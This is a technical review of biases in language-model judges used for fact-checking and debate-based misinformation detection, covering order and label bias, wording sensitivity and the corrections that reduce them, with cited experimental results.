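A judge that changes its verdict after a rewording may be responding to a real difference in meaning, and several of these experiments are open to that objection. Lim and colleagues illustrate their method with "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men", which they treat as two framings of one stereotype. Someone could accept one and reject the other without contradiction. In *Framing QA*, one yes-or-no question asks whether the case is a courts question "based on the user's dissatisfaction with a store that closed permanently". The case does belong under "courts", but the answer key gives "no" because the stated reason doesn't support that category. A model that replied "yes" may have judged the category correctly and ignored the reason.

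One answer is to use minimal pairs, two versions that differ in a single element with a known logical effect. Elkins and Chun defend this approach by arguing that loose paraphrases might legitimately receive different answers. "Truthful" and "not truthful" form a good minimal pair. "Should" and "should not" are weaker because they are contraries, which can both be false, so the researchers needed the human coders to show that models almost never took the middle position. Minimal pairs also cover only a narrow range of rewordings. People who repeat a claim online shorten it, round the figures, or replace "urban areas" with "cities", but they rarely just insert a "not".

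For such changes, the alternative is to have people check that the meaning is unchanged. In *Framing QA*, a language model proposed the different phrasings and specialists accepted or rejected each one. One practising physician checked the medical cases and one finance professional checked the financial ones, so there was no second specialist in either field to disagree. It would be better to have two people check each pair independently and to count how often they differ. Giving this job to a language model would be risky. When Elkins and Chun tried GPT-4o-mini as a substitute for their human coders, it did well on clear support and clear opposition but never used the categories for uncertain or refused answers. A model that does this might also miss the small differences in meaning that matter here.

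Fact-checkers can avoid much of the dispute by establishing the correct verdict for each version separately. For example, if the evidence supports both "52%" and "more than half", a judge that accepts one and rejects the other has made a mistake. This method measures errors after a rewording without requiring the two versions to be equivalent, but it can't show that wording alone caused the error, because one version may be harder to verify.

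### Rewording claims in a debate-based detector

The published experiments on Debate-to-Detect, ED2D, DebateCV and the panel in *More Debate, Same Evidence* didn't reword the claims, so it is still unknown how much these debate-based detectors depend on a claim's wording.

The other results give reason to expect rewording to have some effect, but no good estimate of its size. A debate-based detector may be less sensitive to wording than a single judge because the debaters can restate the claim in their own words. It may also be more sensitive, because an ambiguous phrase gives one side something to argue about, as "confirmed" did in DebateCV's debate over Amy Coney Barrett.

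The emotional wording in "Disgracefully, 52% of Nigeria's current population lives in urban areas" adds an opinion but no fact that would change the verdict on the figure. Tone might still be useful to a system that classifies whole news items as real or fake, if sensational writing is more common in fabricated stories. A test of emotional wording would therefore have to specify whether the detector is judging the claim or the whole item.

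Negating the claim to test the effect of wording also changes the speaking order in a sequential debate. If DebateCV's agents debated the negated Nigeria claim, the Affirmative would still open, but it would argue against the 52% figure, and the defender of the figure would speak second. A changed verdict could then come from the negation or from the new order. To keep the order fixed, the researcher would have to let the Negative open the debate on the negated claim, so that the defender of the 52% figure speaks first in both versions. That defender would be called the Affirmative in one version and the Negative in the other, so the sides would also need neutral labels that stay with the same position in both.

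## Why order and wording matter to a model, and which corrections work

Negating a claim can change a side's speaking position and its label, and either change may affect the judge's verdict. These effects come partly from how language models process text and partly from what they learned in training. A developer who wants to repair a detector needs to tell the causes apart, because a correction for one may not fix another.

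### How a transformer weighs early and late text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention combines information from different tokens. Most language models use causal attention, in which each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. In a debate transcript, the model's representation of the second argument therefore includes information from the first, but not the other way round.

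Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this one-way flow favours the start of a text, and more so with every layer. A small example shows why. Suppose a transcript has three parts: the first argument, the second argument, and a closing instruction, after which the judge writes its verdict. In each layer, every part takes in equal shares of itself and everything before it. After one layer, a third of the information at the instruction comes from each part. By the second layer, the second argument is already half made up of the first, so the first argument's share at the instruction is

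1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 61%

| Layers | First argument | Second argument | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| 3, each part keeping half of its earlier content | 45% | 25% | 30% |

According to the theorem, the first token has practically all the influence once there are enough layers, but this doesn't happen in real models. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute the difference to residual connections, which add each layer's output to what a token already held instead of replacing it. In the last row of the table, which includes a simple version of this, the middle part now has the least influence. This fits the common finding that models overlook information in the middle of long texts. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated how much each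 layer keeps, and compared their predictions with the measured influence of each position in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections.

Positional encoding, the signal that gives a model the order of its tokens, usually pulls the other way. Common versions weaken attention between distant tokens and so favour recent text. For one such encoding, Wu and colleagues showed that in a model with t layers and a decay rate of m per token, the most influential token is about

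t / (eᵐ − 1)

tokens back. With 32 layers, that is about 300 tokens for m = 0.1 and about 50 for m = 0.5. If a transcript ended with two speeches of 200 tokens each, the peak would fall in the first speech in one case and in the second speech in the other. This formula leaves out residual connections, so it is only a rough guide, but it shows how similar designs could favour opposite sides.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, tested the explanation by removing both mechanisms. Their method, PINE, lets two answers attend to each other in both directions and assigns their positions by a measure of relevance instead of by their order in the prompt. They proved that the model's output is then the same in either order, so order can affect the model only through causal attention and positional encoding.

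But they don't determine which side benefits. In the same study, without PINE, Qwen 1.5 with 4 billion parameters picked the better answer 29.5% of the time when it came first and 76.6% when it came second. The 110-billion-parameter version favored the first answer instead, picking the better one 87.2% of the time when it came first and 75.7% when it came second. Training probably accounts for some of this. When Wu and colleagues trained small networks on data in which the relevant item was always first or last, the networks did worst on items in the middle, but this didn't happen when the training data was unbiased. Lukassen and colleagues found only small order effects in LLM judges from 2026, which also suggests that training can offset most of the tendency, assuming these judges still use causal attention.

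The theories describe how much a token affects the model's output, not which argument that effect favors. An argument with more influence could lose because its flaws have more influence too.

### Preferences for certain labels

A model may also be more likely to produce one label than another before it processes any argument. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) attributed most of the models' preference for certain multiple-choice options to the label tokens, such as "A", and a smaller, less regular part to the options' position. GPT-4's strong preference for the label "Con" in recorded debates looks like the same kind of effect.

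Other researchers dispute how much of the preference comes from labels. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated the shuffling experiment behind that conclusion and found results too variable across models to rule out position. When the paper replaced A, B, C and D with rare symbols, the models still favoured some symbols, and shuffling the symbols changed the bias unpredictably. A developer therefore can't assume that an unfamiliar name for a side will be neutral. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), some models avoided option D, but D was always the last option, so either the label or the position could be the cause.

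Much of this evidence comes from the probability a model assigns to the first token of its answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) notes that written answers may not show the same pattern, and its subtitle calls instruction-tuned models "more robust multiple choice selectors than you think". A judge that writes out its reasoning before naming a winner could therefore have a weaker label preference than these measurements suggest.

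### Why close cases flip

A simple model shows how a fixed bias can change some verdicts and leave others alone. It uses log-odds, a scale on which a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)), so that 50% is zero and a more likely win is a larger positive number. Let q be the log-odds that side A would win before an unbiased judge, and b the advantage of coming first. Then

log-odds that A wins when shown first = q + b

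log-odds that A wins when shown second = q − b

| Claim | A shown first | A shown second | Average of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close (q = 0.5, b = 0.8) | 79% | 43% | 62% |
| Clear (q = 3, b = 0.8) | 98% | 90% | 95% |

The bias is the same in both rows, but only the verdict on the close claim flips. If a judge always returns the more probable verdict, its verdict flips whenever q is closer to zero than b is. The flip rate therefore depends on both the judge and how many close claims the dataset contains, which helps explain why the same judge can look steady on one benchmark and unstable on another.

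*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on close cases than the earlier study by Shi and colleagues, because the researchers set how close the answers were before any judge saw them. Their test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions, each with an easy and a hard set of six answers. The easy answers come from six models of very different ability. The hard answers all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a separate scoring model confirmed that they were closer in quality. A judgment was inconsistent if swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict, including to or from a tie. Inconsistency rose from 7.2% on the easy set to 25.0% on the hard one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 14.3% to 43.6% for GPT-5 Chat, and from 22.1% to 57.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

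These rates include random variation between runs, which should also be higher on close pairs. The hard set resembles debates in a detector whose two debaters run on the same model, although debaters argue opposite sides and the evidence may clearly favour one.

Averaging the log-odds of the two orders cancels b and leaves q, but only if coming first helps both sides equally. If the advantage is b₁ for A and b₂ for B, the average is q + (b₁ − b₂)/2, so some bias remains when, for example, a long argument gains more from coming first than a short one. Averaging also requires probabilities, and many judges return only a verdict. With one verdict per order, each side wins once on a close claim, which doesn't show who had the better case. Running the judge many times in each order would help if its verdicts vary from run to run. On the close claim in the table, A would win about 61% of all runs.

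### A new debate has a new strength

The same calculation fails for speaking order because the second debate contains different speeches. Let q₁ be the strength of A's case in the debate that A opens and q₂ its strength in the debate that B opens. If the judge gives an advantage of b to whoever opens,

log-odds that A wins when A opens = q₁ + b

log-odds that A wins when B opens = q₂ − b

The average of the two verdicts is (q₁ + q₂)/2, which cancels the judge's bias but doesn't give the strength of either debate. Half the difference is b + (q₁ − q₂)/2, so we can't tell from the two verdicts whether the judge was biased or the debate changed.

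An experimenter could mistake an unbiased judge for a biased one, or the reverse. Suppose the judge has no bias, but A's case is stronger when A opens (q₁ = 0.5) than when B does (q₂ = −0.9). A's chance of winning drops from 62% to 29% when B opens, so the judge looks biased. Now suppose the judge's bias b is 0.8, q₁ is 0.5 and q₂ is 2.1, because A gains a lot from being able to reply. A has a 79% chance of winning in both debates, so the judge looks stable even though its bias is large enough to flip close cases.

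In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested averaging two debates, which can still be sensible for a detector because neither side has a better reason to speak first. But it requires two whole debates instead of one extra judgment. Each debate would also vary if rerun in the same order, so finding the effect of speaking order on a single claim would take several debates in each order.

Simultaneous speeches avoid this problem, because the judge can read the same debate in both orders. However, debaters can't reply to each other within a round, so a developer may need to add another round. Simultaneous speeches also don't correct the judge's order bias, which was still large when the small models that Carro and colleagues tested read simultaneous debates.

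### Judging both orders

Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares its main title with the earlier study by Shi and colleagues, is the broadest recent comparison of corrections. It tested five judges on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar. One correction had the judge assess each pair in both orders and declared a tie if the verdicts disagreed. Another gave the judge a rubric of five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and a third told it to reason step by step before deciding. The last column of the table shows results for all three combined. Each cell gives the share of verdicts that matched the reference, first on MT-Bench and then on LLMBar.

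| Judge | No correction | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% / 74.0% | 58.8% / 70.0% | 60.0% / 74.0% | 65.2% / 87.0% | 69.5% / 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% / 80.0% | 68.2% / 78.5% | 65.5% / 82.0% | 65.5% / 83.0% | 71.0% / 81.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% / 83.5% | 66.7% / 76.0% | 66.0% / 84.0% | 66.2% / 83.5% | 65.5% / 76.5% |
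| GPT-4o | 65.0% / 73.4% | 66.5% / 62.3% | 64.0% / 71.9% | 65.4% / 76.4% | 65.7% / 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% / 66.5% | 68.0% / 60.0% | 67.2% / 58.5% | 66.0% / 70.5% | 69.5% / 53.5% |

Judging both orders improved agreement on MT-Bench and lowered it on LLMBar. The scoring rule explains the loss, which Soumik takes as evidence that the method is harmful on pairs with a clear right answer. When a judge's verdict flips with the order, the method records a tie. A tie can be correct on MT-Bench, where people called 24% of the pairs ties, but it always counts as an error on LLMBar, where one answer is always better. A judge's LLMBar score is then the share of pairs it gets right in both orders, which equals its average accuracy minus half its flip rate. Judging both orders therefore lowers the score of any judge that ever flips. GPT-4o's score fell by 11.1 points, which implies a flip rate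 of about 22% if it gave no ties to begin with and was about equally accurate in both orders. It would then have been right on about 80% of the pairs it still decided, up from 73% of all pairs. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much it matters that about a fifth of the pairs are left undecided.

When the verdict flips, a detector's developer could send the case to a person or average the judge's probabilities, which gives every case a verdict. Labelling these cases "not enough evidence" would be a mistake, because that label describes the evidence on the claim, and a flip may show only that the judge is unreliable.

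The largest gains on MT-Bench came from the combined method: 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gained almost nothing from any method. Soumik reports that two or three improvements remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, depending on the test. Claude's gain from reasoning is significant in a regression but not in McNemar's test. The combined method needs two calls per pair and costs about $0.001 per judgment for Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 for Claude.

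These gains don't measure how much order bias the corrections removed, because reasoning and rubrics can improve a verdict in other ways. Soumik measured position bias separately, on pairs of identical answers, and found at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 means the judge always prefers the first. This is a weak test, because a judge can recognise identical answers and call a tie. On real pairs, judging in both orders raised the share of ties from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o, so swapping must have changed a fair number of verdicts. Some of those changes were probably noise. The experiments ran from April to June 2025, so the judges are more than a year old.

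PINE achieves order invariance inside the model. Wang and colleagues report gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases on pairs that test reasoning, but their baseline, the score on shuffled pairs, looks too low. Llama 3 8B was right 80.3% of the time when the better answer came first and 66.0% when it came second, so a random mixture of the two orders should score about 73%, but they report 65.3%. PINE scored 73.4%, 8.1 points above the reported baseline but almost equal to the average of the two fixed orders. Compared with each model's own average, PINE gained 3.6 points on Llama 3 70B and 4.7 on Qwen 1.5 110B, but lost 6.9 on Qwen 1.5 72B.

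PINE took about twice as long as ordinary judging, roughly the time needed for two calls. It also requires access to the model's internals, so developers can't use it with judges available only through a company's interface. Because it treats the two texts as an unordered pair, it suits simultaneous speeches better than a sequential debate, where the order shows which speech answers which.

### Names, formatting and the form of the question

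Swapping the order doesn't remove a preference for a name that stays with one side. Let l be the advantage that A gets from its name. If A is "Affirmative" in both orders, the two log-odds are q + b + l and q − b + l, and their average is q + l. To remove l, the developer would have to swap the names too. If the first argument always carries the same name, as with "Answer 1" and "Answer 2", the names change sides with the order, and averaging the two calls cancels both biases.

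Assigning the names at random takes no extra computation and keeps either side from benefiting over many claims, but on any single claim the judge still favours the side that happens to get its preferred name. An alternative to a second call is PriDe, the correction in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, which estimates the model's prior preference for each label and removes it from later answers. PriDe adds very little computation, but it needs the probabilities the model assigns to the labels.

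Asking whether a claim is true and then whether it is false should similarly cancel a lean towards "yes" or "no", like the ones Hwang and colleagues found. If q is the log-odds the judge would give to the claim being true without that lean, and y is the lean towards "yes", then the log-odds of "yes" are q + y for "Is the claim true?" and −q + y for "Is the claim false?" Half the difference between them is q. This works only when the two questions are exact opposites. No such calculation exists for a loose paraphrase, because it may change the strength of the case as well as the phrasing.

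Formatting may be a bigger problem than order. Soumik gave the judges pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and bold type. On a scale from −1 to 1, averaged over both orders, four of the five judges preferred the formatted version by 0.40 to 0.76, and GPT-4o preferred it by 0.10. On factual questions, the same four judges preferred it by 0.70 or more, though each of these figures comes from only 20 judgments. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, so readers may not share the judges' preference. A developer could strip the formatting from both sides' speeches before the judge reads them, which takes almost no effort.

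There is little evidence that telling a judge to ignore order works. Lukassen and colleagues included this instruction in every prompt, and the two older judges they tested still had a large order bias. The newer judges had only a small one, but none of them was tested without the instruction, so it may have made no difference. Soumik's comparison didn't include it. The instruction is easy to add, so there is little reason to leave it out, but a developer shouldn't rely on it.

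### Separate scores and fixed criteria

Scoring each side in a separate call removes presentation order, but the judge can no longer compare the two arguments directly. Feng and colleagues compared the preferences implied by separate scores with those from pairwise judging. On the easy set, the two methods agreed on 77.7% of pairs for GPT-5 Chat and 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the hard set, they agreed on only 41.5% and 32.5%. Some of this disagreement probably comes from equal scores, which count as ties. The comparison doesn't show which method was right, but a developer who switches methods should expect many close verdicts to change.

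Separate scoring also doesn't make a judge neutral where neutrality is appropriate. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected questions on which people disagree, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. Five models often gave neutral answers when asked directly. They took sides much more often as judges, whether they scored the two positions separately, compared them, or judged a debate. All the prompts allowed a neutral answer or a tie.

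Scoring each side separately is also difficult in a debate because the speeches answer each other. A judge that read only the Negative's speeches would see rebuttals of arguments it hadn't read, and couldn't tell whether they misquoted the Affirmative. Separate scoring therefore suits opening statements better than whole debates. Debate-to-Detect doesn't use separate scoring, since each judge reads about both sides and divides seven points between them.

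Rubrics have a mixed record. In Soumik's table, the rubric changed agreement on MT-Bench by between −1.0 and +2.2 points and lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar by 8 points. Feng and colleagues had better results with a rubric that the judge wrote once for each question and then applied to every pair of answers. It reduced inconsistency by 16.1% in relative terms, so a judge that was inconsistent on 40% of pairs would still be inconsistent on about 34%. They take the improvement as evidence that judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next. A detector could similarly have the judge write down what would make a claim true before it reads the debate. For the Nigeria claim, that might include a figure for the current year and a definition of "urban".

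Reasoning before the verdict has better support. In a single call, it raised accuracy on LLMBar for four of Soumik's five judges and left the fifth unchanged. Feng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, became somewhat more consistent at higher reasoning settings. Additional training can also help, but the result depends on the data and the model. Of six judges trained for the task, five were more consistent than the models they started from, by 21% to 35% on the hard set, and one was 10% less consistent.

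### Panels and debates among judges

Adding judges doesn't remove a bias they share. If every judge on a panel reads the arguments in the same order, the average of their log-odds is q plus their average bias, much as repeated runs of one judge repeat its bias. Showing half the panel the arguments in one order and the other half the reverse order would cancel a shared bias without extra calls.

Feng and colleagues tested panels of three different models. They also tested ChatEval, in which three copies of one model act as judges, take roles such as critic and scientist, and discuss the two answers. These judges debate the verdict, whereas a detector's judge reads a debate over a claim. The table shows how often swapping the order of the answers changed the result.

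| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model in the stronger panel | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Stronger panel | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Best single model in the weaker panel | 13.3% | 41.5% |
| Weaker panel | 11.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 4B alone | 12.9% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, debate among three copies | 33.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3 30B alone | 18.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3 30B, debate among three copies | 26.1% | 51.8% |

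The panels were slightly more consistent than their best member but needed three times as many calls. Debate made the judges less consistent in three of four comparisons. The exception was Qwen3 30B on the hard set, and that improvement is doubtful because, in the study's main results, the same model was inconsistent on only 41.3% of the hard pairs alone, compared with 51.8% with debate. Feng and colleagues also tried one round instead of two, a different mix of roles, and simultaneous speeches. Every version was less consistent than a judge without debate.

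In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline with a simpler design. A judge gave its verdict, a critic challenged it, and the judge then kept or revised the verdict. The judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Before the debate, 77.2% of its verdicts on MT-Bench stayed the same after a swap. After one round, that fell to 75.4% with Llama 3.3 70B as critic, 69.6% with a second copy of the judge, 62.1% with GPT-4o mini, and 59.4% with DeepSeek-V3. Two more rounds recovered little of the loss.

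Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but a simpler explanation is that the prompt, which encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, made the verdicts more random. With a copy of itself as critic, the judge also became less consistent in the other three tests. Its consistency fell from 73.6% to 65.4% when one answer was lengthened, from 72.8% to 68.7% when a majority opinion was mentioned, and from 79.5% to 72.3% when the judge reasoned about the question first. Noise would lower all four figures. Running the debate a second time on unchanged input would show how much of the decline is noise. In either case, the judge became less reliable. Prompts that make a judge less agreeable might limit the damage, as they partly did for the strong model in Xu and colleagues' teams.

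A meta-judge, a model that reads several independent judgments and then decides, worked better in the same study. Bias stayed at about the level of a single judge when the meta-judge chose the best judgment, and fell lower when it wrote a new verdict based on all of them. Adding an agent that used PINE helped the debates but made little difference to the meta-judge. In a detector, the judges could read the transcript separately, with half of them reading it in each order if the speeches were simultaneous. The meta-judge could then read their verdicts in shuffled order, as it did in the experiment.
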